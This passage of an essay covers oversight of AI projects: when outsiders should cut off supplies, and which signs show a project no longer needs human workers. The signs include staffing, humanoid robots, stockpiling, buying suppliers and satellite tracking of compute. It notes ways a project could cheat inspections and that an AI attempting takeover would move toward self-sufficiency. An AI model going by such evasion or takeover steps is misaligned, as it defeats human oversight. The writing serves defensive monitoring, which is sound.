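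Whether to give a warning depends on the aim. A government that wants to stop a project would do best to act without notice, before the project can stockpile. One that wants a concession has to announce its threat and allow time for an answer, which the project can use to stockpile. Suppliers could reduce this problem by renting out equipment instead of selling it, or by delivering only a month's worth of parts at a time. They could also agree early on the conditions for a cutoff, while a cutoff would still cost them little, and impose it only if inspectors found that the project had met those conditions. Getting competing firms to sign such an agreement would be hard, and enforcing it would be harder.

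### Signs that a threshold is near

To act at the right moment, outside actors need some idea of how dependent the project still is. One measure is the number of people the AI systems still need. In her exchange with Lee, Cotra suggested tracking this number over time by recording what people do and what robots do in TSMC's factories, the power plants and the rest of the stack.

The total number of people remaining could mislead outsiders unless it came with a list of their jobs. A project with 2,000 people can lose half of them and carry on if they can all do each other's work, but if only 20 of them can repair a certain machine, the project depends on those 20.

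Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. If robotics advanced rapidly but produced few humanoids, that would suggest to him that people were still essential. Cotra would watch automation of any kind. Specialised machines could greatly reduce the number of people needed, but if Lee is right, that number would reach zero only after robots could do the remaining tasks.

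Outsiders could shorten the ambiguous period that Cotra expects by running tests that stop short of a full cutoff. For example, inspectors could have a power plant run for three months with its staff at home and count how often the staff are called back. A project could cheat by replacing every worn part the week before, so the test would have to last longer than the parts do. It could also hide its self-sufficiency by calling people back when it didn't need them.

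Purchases are another clue. If the invented project with 100,000 chips loses 10 per cent of them a year, it needs about 10,000 replacements. If it buys 30,000 a year without adding any power capacity, it is probably stockpiling. Building private power plants is a weaker sign, because companies have good commercial reasons to do so. A dam or a solar farm with batteries would be stronger evidence than a gas plant that depends on a pipeline.

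A project might also start buying its suppliers. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AI companies could take over parts of the production stack that other firms are slow to automate. That would also be normal business, and it would bring the company closer to self-sufficiency whether or not anyone intended it. She also thinks an AI system attempting a takeover in the near future would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for those steps.

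Outsiders can already see large sites fairly well. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, the cooling equipment, company statements and the efficiency of the chips to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

Goods in transit are much harder to follow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, and its estimates of the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* offers only the hope that the US government secretly has a credible figure. Since outsiders are this unsure about some of the most closely watched goods in the world,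 they would probably also miss a warehouse full of pumps and filters.
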